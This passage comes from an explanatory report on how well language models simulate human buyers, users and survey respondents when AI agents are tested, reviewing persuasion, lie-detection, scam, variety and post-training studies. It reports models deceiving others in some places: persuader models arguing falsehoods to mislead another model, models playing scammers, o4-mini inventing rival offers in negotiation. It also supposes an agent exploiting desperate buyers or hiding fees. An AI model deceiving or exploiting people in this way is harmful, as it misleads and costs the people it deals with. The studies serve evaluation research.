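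When playing the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 32%, while the real posters had accepted 50%. That 50% comes from the way the researchers chose the replies, and the models weren't told this, so the rates show that models differ widely but not whether a model is too receptive in general. Even two Qwen models from the same generation differed, with the smaller one accepting more replies than the real posters had and the larger one accepting fewer.

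The prompt had just as large an effect. Chen and colleagues also asked the models to act as outside observers and predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. Acceptance rates fell for all eight models, and Gemini's dropped from about 80% to about 20%. People, by contrast, tend to assume that others are easier to persuade than they are themselves. In most respects, the observer prompt also made the models weigh features of the text more like people do. A developer who wants to know how a buyer would react might therefore do better to ask a model to predict the reaction than to have it play the buyer, though this doesn't provide a buyer for the agent to talk to.

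*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar spread between models. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their decisions in almost half of the morally ambiguous scenarios, while other models mostly kept theirs. When the right choice was clearer, persuasion had little effect. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. That pattern isn't reliable for simulators, since GPT-5.5 was one of the more receptive models in the ChangeMyView comparison.

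Chen and colleagues then asked which features of a post or reply were associated with persuasion. In the table, a number above 1 means the odds of persuasion rose with the feature, and one below 1 means they fell.

| Feature | People | Models playing the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Reply introduces new vocabulary | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses definite language, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
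| Reply uses "we" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |
| Original post is longer | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Original post often uses "I" and "my" | 0.99 (not significant) | 1.16 |

People and models both favoured long replies with links. The clearest difference was that people were more open to replies that brought in something new, while models were more open to replies that stayed close to the original post. In the car sale, a real nurse worried about mileage might be persuaded when the agent mentions that the timing belt is new. A simulated nurse might respond better to a longer discussion of mileage.

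Formatting such as bullet points had about the same effect on models (1.05) as on people (1.06), although Chen and colleagues also say that models respond to it more. The effect was statistically significant only for the models, which supplied eight times as many judgements.

Emotion and credibility are harder to assess. Purely emotional replies persuaded posters 42% of the time and models 24% of the time on average, but there were only about 60 of them, or 1% of the sample. The evidence on credibility is somewhat better. About 900 replies combined logic, emotion and an appeal to experience or authority, and they persuaded people 57% of the time and models 66% of the time. In PersuasionTrace, people were persuaded less when the persuader did more to present itself as credible, but this is only a correlation in a small sample. A seller who claims twenty years of experience may therefore impress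 a simulated buyer more than a real one.

The posters in ChangeMyView asked strangers to challenge them, so they were probably more willing to change their minds than someone defending a budget. For negotiation, the comparison is therefore better evidence about which kinds of argument work than about how often they work.

### Telling lies from truths

A persuadee may respond sensibly to an honest argument and still accept a false one. Most people tend to believe what others tell them, a habit known as truth bias. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) explain it with truth-default theory in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*. Because most communication is honest, people assume honesty until something makes them suspicious, such as an inconsistency, a hidden motive or a warning from someone else.

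People are also poor at detecting lies. Loconte and colleagues cite reviews that found lay people do about as well as chance, and a study of interview transcripts in which lay judges were right 54.7% of the time and experts 59.4%. Even a confident warning may not help. In their own experiment, 373 participants judged statements after seeing the verdict of a supposed AI lie detector. The more confident the verdict was, the more participants departed from it, especially if it accused someone of lying.

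Early chatbots seemed far more likely than people to judge a statement true. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Markowitz and Hancock in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard judged almost every statement true, even when the prompt encouraged suspicion. Their accuracy was similar to people's. The paper also describes a 2025 study by Markowitz and Levine in which Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to judge what people said about their friends as true, but leaned heavily towards calling people liars when it judged videos of interviews about cheating. Telling the model to judge as an FBI agent or as an undergraduate made no meaningful difference.

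Their 2026 experiment suggests one reason results vary so much. Four models judged whether 700 statements were true. The statements came from hotel reviews, court testimony, descriptions of friends and interviews about cheating, and about half were lies. Each prompt included one of seven theories of deception, and half the prompts also included passages from research on that theory. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.6% of the time and labelled 58.3% of the statements as true. If exactly half the statements were lies, the models labelled about 63% of the truths and 54% of the lies as true.

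The theory in the prompt hardly affected accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, but it affected trust much more. With the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable detail as a sign of lying, the models called only 32.2% of statements true. With truth-default theory, they called 88.1% true. The overall 58.3% therefore depends on which seven theories Markowitz and Levine chose, and isn't the models' default level of trust. A developer could make a simulated car buyer trusting or suspicious with a few lines in the prompt, but a more suspicious buyer would also reject more of the seller's honest statements.

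In these experiments, the model has to judge whether a statement is a lie, which gives it a reason to be suspicious. Nobody asks a car buyer to judge each sentence, so a simulator that can spot a doubtful claim when asked might accept the same claim while playing a cheerful buyer. Buyers can also check some claims, for example by asking for the service record, so a realistic simulator should ask for evidence about as often as people do.

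One test by Dementaviciute and colleagues comes closer to deception in conversation. A persuader model writes a paragraph supporting a false answer to a factual question, and GPT-4.1 mini then answers the question. Many persuaders refused or corrected the falsehood. When they did argue for it, the typical model misled GPT-4.1 mini 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 91% of the time. The test doesn't include human participants, who might also be misled if they didn't know the answer.

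### Simulated scam victims

A scam combines persuasion with deception and gives the victim something to lose. Scams don't work well on simulated people in most tests, which suggests that simulated people aren't generally gullible.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, had eight models play scammers and their targets in 18,648 English and Chinese conversations of up to ten turns. The scam succeeded in 4.1% of conversations in one language and 5.4% in the other. The target identified the scam in about a third of conversations, and many of the rest ended without a result or broke down because of a model's safety rules. Yuan and colleagues warn that these figures don't estimate how often scams work in the real world. Their prompt also described the target as an ordinary user in a potentially suspicious situation, a warning real victims seldom get.

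Older models varied more. In *Can LLMs be Scammed?*, Sehwag, Patel and colleagues (2024) described 37 scams to each model, such as an online offer of two concert tickets for $1,200, and asked whether it would accept. Excluding unusable answers, GPT-3.5 accepted 22%, GPT-4 9% and Llama 2 3%. When they had GPT-4 rewrite the scams to make the scammer more likeable, its own acceptance rate rose to 26%. Making the offer seem scarce didn't raise the rate, apparently because models treat urgency as a warning sign. The counts are small, with 9% being about three scams and 26% about nine.

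Personas had less predictable effects. A persona alert to scams cut acceptance to 3% or less in all three models. A persona designed to be an ideal victim, such as someone desperate to surprise a partner with concert tickets, raised GPT-4's acceptance rate from 9% to 19% but lowered GPT-3.5's from 22% to 9%. A developer can't assume that describing a simulated person as vulnerable will make it behave like one.

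Neither scam simulation tested people, but *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) did, in a controlled study of how trust develops. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners. They believed both were human, but one was a language model. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The volunteers reported trusting the model more, and 46% complied with its request, while 18% complied with the human partner's. The two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had only six hours of training, so the difference may not come entirely from trust.

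Installing a harmless app is a much smaller step than sending money to a stranger, so the 46% can't be compared with the 5% in the simulated scams. The volunteers also had a week of friendly conversation to build trust, while the simulated targets had ten turns and a hint that something was wrong. A simulated buyer may be realistic in turning down a stranger's offer, but a developer can learn little from that about how a person would treat an agent they had come to like.

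## How much human variety do simulators lose?

Simulators lose a large part of human variety. Simulated people differ from one another less than real people do. When the prompt states a simulated person's group, the differences between groups are often wrong. Simulators also leave out some things people do only occasionally.

Suppose a developer simulates two hundred buyers for the hatchback. If every simulated nurse offers between £5,400 and £5,600, while real nurses offer anything from £4,000 to £6,000, the simulation varies too little within the group. If simulated buyers over 60 all struggle with the messaging app, while most real ones don't, it gets the differences between groups wrong. The simulation may also leave out rare buyers. Perhaps one real buyer in two hundred is so desperate for a car that she will agree to almost anything, but no simulated buyer is.

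Leaving out desperate buyers matters most for safety, because an agent's worst behaviour may harm only a few people. If simulated ordinary buyers vary too little, the developer gets a poor estimate of how the agent treats them. But if a type of buyer is missing, the developer has no estimate for that type, and the average result will look fine.

### Chatbot users who want help with code or writing

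Mehri and colleagues made the broadest comparison of behaviour. They had 24 simulators (22 general-purpose models and two fine-tuned ones) play WildChat users who wanted help with code or writing, then measured how far each simulator's mix of behaviours was from that of real users. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence for some of the simulators, where 0 means the two mixes are identical and 0.69 means they don't overlap.

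| Who plays the user | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, compared with other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| humanlm-opinion (fine-tuned) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8B (fine-tuned) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

On coding, even the best simulator is about nine times as far from real users as real users are from one another. Simulators do worse on writing, and the best score there, UserLM-8B's, is inflated because the model's training data overlaps with the test conversations. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion on both tasks.

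Part of the gap may come from the assistant. The real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, and real people might also have behaved differently with Qwen. The baseline doesn't account for this, because it compares real users with other real users who all talked to ChatGPT. But all 24 simulators talked to the same Qwen model, so the assistant can't be the reason their distances on coding range from 0.25 to 0.61.

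The gap varies by behaviour. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, the distance was only 0.126 for how users make requests and 0.202 for how they supply background, but 0.550 for communication style. UserLM-8B did much better on style, at 0.356, so fine-tuning seems to help most where general-purpose models are weakest.

Mehri and colleagues also examined which user behaviours Gemini 3.1 Pro captured when simulating coding conversations. They sorted the clusters by whether they held mainly real users, mainly simulated users or a balance of both, then identified the words distinctive of each kind. Gemini was good at capturing how users ask for alternatives, reject proposed solutions and point out errors. It missed terse messages, blunt commands and purely transactional exchanges. It also added a lot of enthusiasm, including thanks, greetings and farewells that real users seldom wrote.

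Some of the distinctive words for missed behaviour are fragments such as "did respond" and "evaluation occurred". They probably come from descriptions like "did not respond" and "no evaluation occurred", with common words such as "not" and "no" removed. If so, Gemini also failed to reproduce users who take an answer and leave without comment. A car buyer who reads the seller's reply and never writes again would be a similar case.

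It's less clear whether simulators mainly miss human behaviours or invent new ones. The forward and backward divergences, which should separate the two faults, are nearly equal for most simulators (0.260 and 0.256 for Gemini on coding). That would mean the simulated population isn't just a narrower version of the real one. However, the published figures can't be ordinary KL divergences. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences, so its limit here would be 0.129, but the paper reports 0.246. Mehri and colleagues also interpret a higher forward figure for one set of dialogue labels as a sign that simulators lack diversity. Two groups of real users show almost the same imbalance on those labels (0.630 against 0.414), so the imbalance probably comes from the measure.

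### Do several simulators add up to a crowd?

Using several models may not recover much of the missing variety, because most models play people in much the same way. When Mehri and colleagues compared the 24 simulators with one another on both tasks, 30% of the 552 comparisons gave a distance below 0.10. Models from the same family were the most alike. The most typical simulator, Qwen3.5-122B, was 0.14 from the others on average, but 0.39 from real users on coding and 0.58 on writing. (These distances are only roughly comparable, because the clusters weren't the same.) So an agent's success with five simulated buyers, each played by a different model, is much weaker evidence than success in five independent tests.

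A few simulators do differ clearly from the others, especially UserLM-8B, whose average distance from them was 0.41. Mehri and colleagues therefore tried pairs, choosing one of the two simulators at random for each conversation. In theory, an even mixture can't be further from people than its two simulators are on average, so a pair is only useful if it is closer to people than the better simulator alone.

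| Pair | Coding: better half | Coding: pair | Writing: better half | Writing: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.226 | 0.466 | 0.459 |
| GPT-5.4 and UserLM-8B | 0.248 | 0.257 | 0.411 | 0.401 |
| gpt-oss-120b and UserLM-8B | 0.343 | 0.309 | 0.411 | 0.438 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.346 | 0.545 | 0.572 |

The gains from pairing simulators are small. Of the eleven pairs, six beat the better of their two simulators on coding and seven on writing, but only four did on both. Mehri and colleagues say that pairing the unusual simulators with strong ones improves the results on writing, but three of those eight pairs did worse on writing than their better simulator alone. The best pair on coding is still about eight times as far from real users as real users are from one another.

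Mixing two models also can't produce behavior that neither model shows, however well the pair is chosen. Combining one model's polite buyers with another's hagglers gives a more realistic crowd, but that crowd won't include a buyer who loses interest if neither model ever produces one.

### Shoppers in four countries

WildChat users are anonymous and probably include a lot of programmers, so Mehri and colleagues can't say which groups the simulators represent badly. Seshadri and colleagues could identify those groups because they recruited participants by country, age and dialect. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played customers in 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. Each person did four tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, and GPT-4o also played the simulated customers. The researchers removed names and personality cues from the instructions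 so that the simulated customer had no particular identity.

With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for simulated customers. The totals are fairly close, but the outcome calibration error was 15.1 percentage points, mostly because the simulated rate was too low on the hardest tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones. The results for separate groups vary a good deal (the error columns give the outcome calibration error):

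| Group | Success, ages 18–34 | Success, ages 35–54 | Success, ages 55+ | Error, ages 18–34 | Error, ages 35–54 | Error, ages 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% | 13.0 | 11.3 | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 18.9 | 21.6 | 20.5 |
| India | 46.2% | – | – | 18.9 | – | – |
| Kenya | 43.5% | – | – | 15.6 | – | – |
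| Nigeria | 43.7% | – | – | 17.6 | – | – |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, and on 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who saw only the simulated result would overestimate the second group's success rate by more than ten points. After Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. The gap in success rates grew with age, from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were over 55.

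The study doesn't show that dialect caused the gap. All the speakers of Standard American English were white and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, and the researchers asked what English people used every day, not how they wrote to a chatbot. The two groups' messages were about equally long and polite, but the agent made different kinds of errors with each group. It took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% of those with speakers of Standard American English. The agent may have misunderstood speakers of African American Vernacular English more often, or they may have passed on different details from the instructions.

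The calibration errors are also partly noise. Most groups had about 40 people, which gives roughly 27 conversations at each level of difficulty, and with so few, even a perfect simulator would show an error of around 7 points by chance. Chance adds a similar amount of error to groups of similar size, so it doesn't explain the gap between dialects. But it does make the order of India, Kenya and Nigeria unreliable, and the agent's success rates in those countries didn't differ significantly either.

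In some habits, the simulated customer fell outside the range of the human groups, so it didn't imitate even Americans well. It asked a question in 18.8% of its turns, while the groups ranged from 4.3% in Nigeria to 14.5% among young speakers of Standard American English. It was also polite more often than the most polite group (24.0% of turns).

Changing the prompt improved the fit for some groups and worsened it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulator to use polite words only once or twice in a conversation, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indians, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Under the new prompt, 11 of the 18 tasks also moved to a different level of difficulty, though some of them would probably have moved even if the researchers had rerun the old prompt.

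The agent's success rate also varied by nearly 9 points depending on which model played the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, with GPT-4o still as the agent, success was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may play the customer better, or it may have seen the tasks in training, since τ-bench was public by then. Either way, two developers who tested the same agent with different simulators could reach quite different conclusions about it.

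### Why groups can look both flattened and exaggerated

Research on simulated survey respondents finds that models make people too alike but also exaggerate the differences between groups. Surveys only measure answers to fixed questions, so they can't show how a simulated buyer would respond to an evasive seller. But they cover far more people and topics than the studies of conversation, and they help explain how both findings can be right.

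*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the largest test, compared people with their digital twins, which are simulated versions of particular people. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with one person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions on subjects from personality to economic preferences. The people and their twins then answered the same new questions in 19 studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and politics.

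The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. The detailed personal information made the twins only slightly more accurate. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given just 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for twins given no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. The detail did help the model tell people apart, but the correlation between twins and their humans was still low, at 0.20, compared with 0.15 with demographics alone. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

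The twins matched people's average answers better than they matched individuals' answers. Their average was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the people's, roughly as good an estimate as asking eight to ten real people.

Peng and colleagues also conclude that twins stereotype. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answer of a twin with a full history differed on average by 0.132 from that of a twin given only the demographic facts, and by 0.252 from the real person's. This evidence is indirect, because two sets of answers from the same model are likely to resemble each other whatever is in the prompt. Still, the twins with full histories differed more from twins given no information (0.175) than from the demographic ones, so the demographic facts evidently influenced the answers considerably.

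The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal (Smith and colleagues, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that real and simulated car buyers both come in two equally large groups, younger and older:

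| | Real buyers | Simulated buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, younger group | £5,200 | £5,400 |
| Average offer, older group | £5,000 | £4,800 |
| Difference between the groups | £200 | £600 |
| Standard deviation within each group | £500 | £100 |
| Standard deviation over all buyers | £510 | £316 |

The variance over all buyers is the variance within the groups plus the variance between their averages. The simulator tripled the difference between the groups but removed so much variation within them that the simulated buyers as a whole are more alike than the real ones. Studies of such a simulator will therefore report flattening if they measure the overall spread and exaggeration if they compare the groups. One can also guess a simulated buyer's age from their offer almost every time, which would be impossible with real buyers.

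Studies also differ in what the prompt tells the model. Seshadri and colleagues' usual prompt gave the simulator no age, dialect or country, so the same simulated customers represented every group and could not show differences between groups. When the researchers added a typical first name and a city, the agent's success rate ranged from 47.8% with "Nigerian" customers to 55.6% with "Indian" ones. Among real participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria, the range was less than 3 points. The wider simulated range could be chance rather than exaggeration, because the simulated figures varied by about 4 to 7 points from run to run. The researchers saw no obvious stereotypes in the conversations. The added details reduced the calibration error for Indians by 7.9 points and raised it for Kenyans by 8.6.

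Adding a group label can therefore replace one error with another. *Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) reports that Courtney Kennedy, Pew's vice president of methods and innovation, sees both errors in AI-generated polling, which she says can stereotype demographic groups and understate disagreement in public opinion.

Simulated respondents also represent some groups worse than others. The twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew study, reports especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The result for Black adults is consistent with the τ-bench result, although the Pew study measured opinions and the τ-bench study measured success in returning a lamp or a keyboard. Neither study tested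 bargaining or persuasion, but a developer of a car-selling agent would be unwise to assume that simulated buyers represent all customers equally well.

### Behaviour too rare to show up in a score

Distances between simulated and real users barely reflect rare behaviour. Suppose 1% of real buyers do something a simulator never does, such as agreeing to a price they can't afford, and the simulator is otherwise perfect. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between simulated and real buyers would be about 0.0035. Mehri and colleagues found a divergence of 0.028 between two groups of real users on coding, so the effect of the missing behaviour would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between samples of people.

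Looking at the behaviours directly doesn't solve this. Mehri and colleagues analysed distinctive words in descriptions of 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated conversations, keeping only terms that appeared in at least 50 descriptions. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but a behaviour seen in only 20 real users would not appear in the list of missed behaviours, however serious it was.

Rare behaviour is hard to find even with real people. If one buyer in two hundred is desperate enough to agree to anything, a developer needs about 600 conversations with real buyers for a 95% chance of meeting at least one. If a simulator never plays such a buyer, running more conversations won't help the developer find one.

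A behaviour can also be common among people but rare in simulation. In studies that included one on marketplace fees and surcharges, Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions, while the people they simulated often didn't know the answers. If an agent hides a fee in the small print, the buyers at risk are those who don't know to look for it, and a population of well-informed twins may contain none of them.

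Developers can add unusual buyers to a simulation. Mehri and colleagues point out that a simulator which departs from the real mix of users may be useful for stress tests, which need more examples of rare or hostile behaviour than ordinary data contain. A developer could write fifty desperate buyers and see whether the agent exploits them. This works only for the kinds of buyer the developer thinks of, and only if the model can play them convincingly, which it often failed to do with the personas for ideal scam victims. It also can't show how often the agent would do harm in practice, because the developer decided how many desperate buyers to include.

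## Why do language models play people this way?

The best-supported explanation is post-training, which turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. It makes simulated people more alike and makes models worse at predicting how people react to each other over several rounds. Three other causes probably contribute, though the evidence for them is weaker: the prompt gives the simulator too much information, safety training makes selfish and deceitful characters harder to play, and the simulator has nothing at stake.

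### The habits of an assistant

Developers reward an assistant for complete, courteous and well-organised answers. If this changes how the model writes in general, telling it to play a tired nurse may not undo the change. The simulators in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* had a prompt saying that users make typos, find typing an effort and spread information over several turns. With this prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed to reproduce real users' terse messages and added thanks and greetings.

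*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily a model playing a user slips back into acting as an assistant. In one test, GPT-4o played a user who had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in its role only 39% of the time and otherwise offered an answer. In another test, the assistant suggested helping with something else, and GPT-4o stuck to its original request 71% of the time. No people took these tests for comparison, and some might have guessed an answer too.

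To test whether post-training causes such habits, researchers compare a post-trained model with its base model, which has only learned to predict text. Mehri and colleagues did this with one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, playing users who wanted help with writing. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users was 0.609 for the post-trained version and 0.557 for the base version. Two groups of real users differ by 0.020, so switching to the base version removed only about 9% of the post-trained version's excess over that level. Mehri and colleagues call the result preliminary.

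Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) ran a much larger test in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, with 120 pairs of models and 10,050 decisions that people had made in games. In the persuasion game, a seller describes a product to a buyer in each of 20 rounds and profits from every sale, whether or not the product is good. Each model read the rules and the game so far. The researchers rescaled the probabilities it gave to the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject", so that they added to 1, then correlated them with what people did.

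| Game | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing a shrinking sum | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games, such as the prisoner's dilemma | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 213 | 22 |

Base models still won about five to one when both versions received identical prompts, so the prompt format doesn't explain the result. But post-trained models won about four to one on games that people played only once. They also predicted better in the first round of repeated games, but lost that advantage as the players built up a history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes predictions towards how people ought to act, which works for simple choices but not for grudges and retaliation. A post-trained model might therefore predict the nurse's response to an opening price quite well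 but her response to a third evasive answer badly.

The lopsided score doesn't show that post-trained models are too agreeable. A correlation can be perfect even if every prediction is too high. The count of wins ignores their size. Choosing between "accept" and "reject" is also much simpler than writing a buyer's messages.

Across a wider range of behaviour, the effect of post-training looks small. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how much probability models gave to each response in records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Models trained to follow instructions did worse than their base models by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and reasoning models by 0.14. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small. But the gap has grown from 0.02 in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

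Further training can also make a model more human-like. Centaur, fine-tuned on an earlier set of such records, beat its base model by 0.28 on new tasks. The harm therefore seems to come from what developers usually reward, not from further training itself.

One comparison favours post-trained models, at least when the models are only prompted. Naous and colleagues measured how well Llama models predicted real users' messages, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between. Given a summary of the user's goal, the base version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 48.1 on WildChat, and the post-trained version had 21.4. The base version also did worse in all the other comparisons, perhaps because base models are poor at following instructions to act as a user. But when they trained both versions on real users' messages, the models that started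 from the base version predicted new users' messages better.

### How a preference for courtesy removes variety

Post-training has a much clearer effect on variety. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed three pairs of base and post-trained models using 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. The models answered as Americans in general or as members of a group, such as Democrats or Protestants. Measured by shared two-word phrases, the post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' were. Base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Post-training may therefore be a source of both the lack of variety and the exaggerated differences between groups.

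Base models weren't accurate either. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution. That share was 25% to 27% for the base models and 37% to 46% for the post-trained ones. Spreading the answers evenly over the four options would have given 27%.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, trace the loss of variety to the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Developers commonly reward the responses people prefer, and add a penalty for moving away from the base model's probabilities. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

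new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a base model plays car buyers who ask polite questions 50% of the time, haggle hard 30% of the time and leave 20% of the time. If politeness earns one point more than the other two and β is 0.5, its weight grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. After rescaling, 88% of buyers are polite, 7% haggle and 5% leave. A moderate preference has nearly removed two common types of buyer. (Developers reward the assistant's own replies, so the example assumes that the preference carries over when the model plays a buyer.)

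If this explanation is right, post-training should do the most harm where people differ most. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and post-trained models on questions from 20 data sets. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points where people largely agreed, and lowered them where people's answers were most evenly spread. But the post-trained models stated a percentage for each answer, while the researchers read the base models' probabilities directly, so the two versions weren't doing quite the same task.

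Lost variety can't be the only problem. Binz and colleagues found that models' most likely answer matched people's less often after post-training. If post-training had only made the models too sure of the same answers, their most likely answer would have matched people's at least as often as before.

### A simulator that knows the whole script

In the car sale, each side keeps its price limit private. A simulation loses this information asymmetry if one model writes both sides. Many researchers produced conversations that way in 2024. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared this method with using two separate models, each given only its own character's goals and secrets.

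When one model wrote both sides of a second-hand sale, 94% of the conversations ended in a deal, compared with 30% when separate models wrote each side. In another scenario, two strangers at a party tried to find a friend they had in common. The friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation when one model wrote both sides, and 39% of the way through with separate models.

The researchers also tried separate models that could see each other's goals and secrets. These found the common friend about as well as the single writer but achieved their goals in the sales less often. Knowing the other side's limit doesn't fully explain the easy deals. A single writer can also decide that the sale goes through.

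This habit can spread through training data. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations that a single model had written. The fine-tuned model reached a deal in 93% of sales negotiations, even though each side again had its own secrets. The models in this experiment are old, but a developer who trains a simulated buyer on negotiations written this way could still have the same problem.

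Tests such as τ-bench now separate the agent from the simulated customer, but the customer's prompt usually contains the whole task. In early trials, Naous and colleagues found that a simulator given every detail in its instructions repeated those details, so they used broad summaries of the user's goal instead. Even then, GPT-4o's messages shared 7.7% of their words with the summary, compared with 1.7% for real users, who never saw the summary and so could not copy from it.

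The τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues is a better comparison because its human participants received the same written tasks as the simulators. The humans still gave out information more slowly than the simulators did, so having a full set of instructions can't fully explain the difference. Post-training, which rewards complete answers, probably contributes too.

### Selfish and dishonest characters

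Safety training discourages models from deceiving or harming people, which may make it harder for them to play someone who does. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 characters, mostly from novels. A language-model judge deducted points whenever a model's words or actions didn't fit the character. Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

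The largest drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so models struggle even with characters who are selfish but not cruel. This matters for bargaining, because an ordinary car buyer has to put their own interests first. The models also tended to replace scheming with open anger. In one scene between two manipulative rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match. A model playing a buyer might likewise insult the seller instead of bluffing.

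The experiment doesn't establish that safety training is responsible. Yi and colleagues tested no base models, and the judge was a language model that might misread deceitful characters. They cite the low villain scores of Claude models, which they describe as strongly safety-trained, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max scored even lower. Among the villains' negative traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness drew some of the largest deductions. But loyal characters lost more points than manipulative ones at every moral level where both appeared, and there is no obvious reason safety training would make loyalty harder to portray.

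Other studies partly support this explanation. Hu and colleagues found that even the best models were very poor at predicting answers to questionnaires about Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others) and conspiracy beliefs. The models were also very poor at predicting which jokes people find funny, so unfamiliarity with human taste may be part of the cause.

Shapira and colleagues compared base models with post-trained ones in bargaining and price negotiation. Even with a selfish persona added to the prompt, base models predicted people's choices better in 100 of 106 comparisons, so the persona evidently wasn't enough to close the gap. This doesn't separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of post-training, however, and some models bluff readily. In the house-sale experiment by Shah and colleagues, o4-mini invented alternative offers more than twice as often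 as people did.

### Nothing to lose

A real buyer can lose money, get tired of haggling, feel embarrassed about walking away, or remember being cheated by the last seller. A model can describe all of this without going through any of it. That difference seems likely to make simulated buyers too patient and trusting, but the experiments above don't isolate its effect.

The limited evidence suggests that stakes are only part of the explanation. The participants in the τ-bench study weren't returning their own purchases either, yet they were terser and less polite than most simulators. Base models have no more at stake than post-trained ones, so stakes can't explain why base models predicted people better in repeated games. Those games also included a simple form of being cheated, since some buyers in the persuasion game could look back at how honest the seller had been.

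Simulators respond to stakes that a prompt describes, such as the costs of delay in Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations. It is unclear whether a described loss affects a model the way a real one affects a person. One could test this by paying some human buyers a flat fee and letting others keep whatever they save, then describing each arrangement to simulators playing the buyers. If stakes matter, the two groups of people should behave differently, and the simulators should show the same difference if descriptions are a good substitute for real stakes.

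### Are more capable models better simulators?

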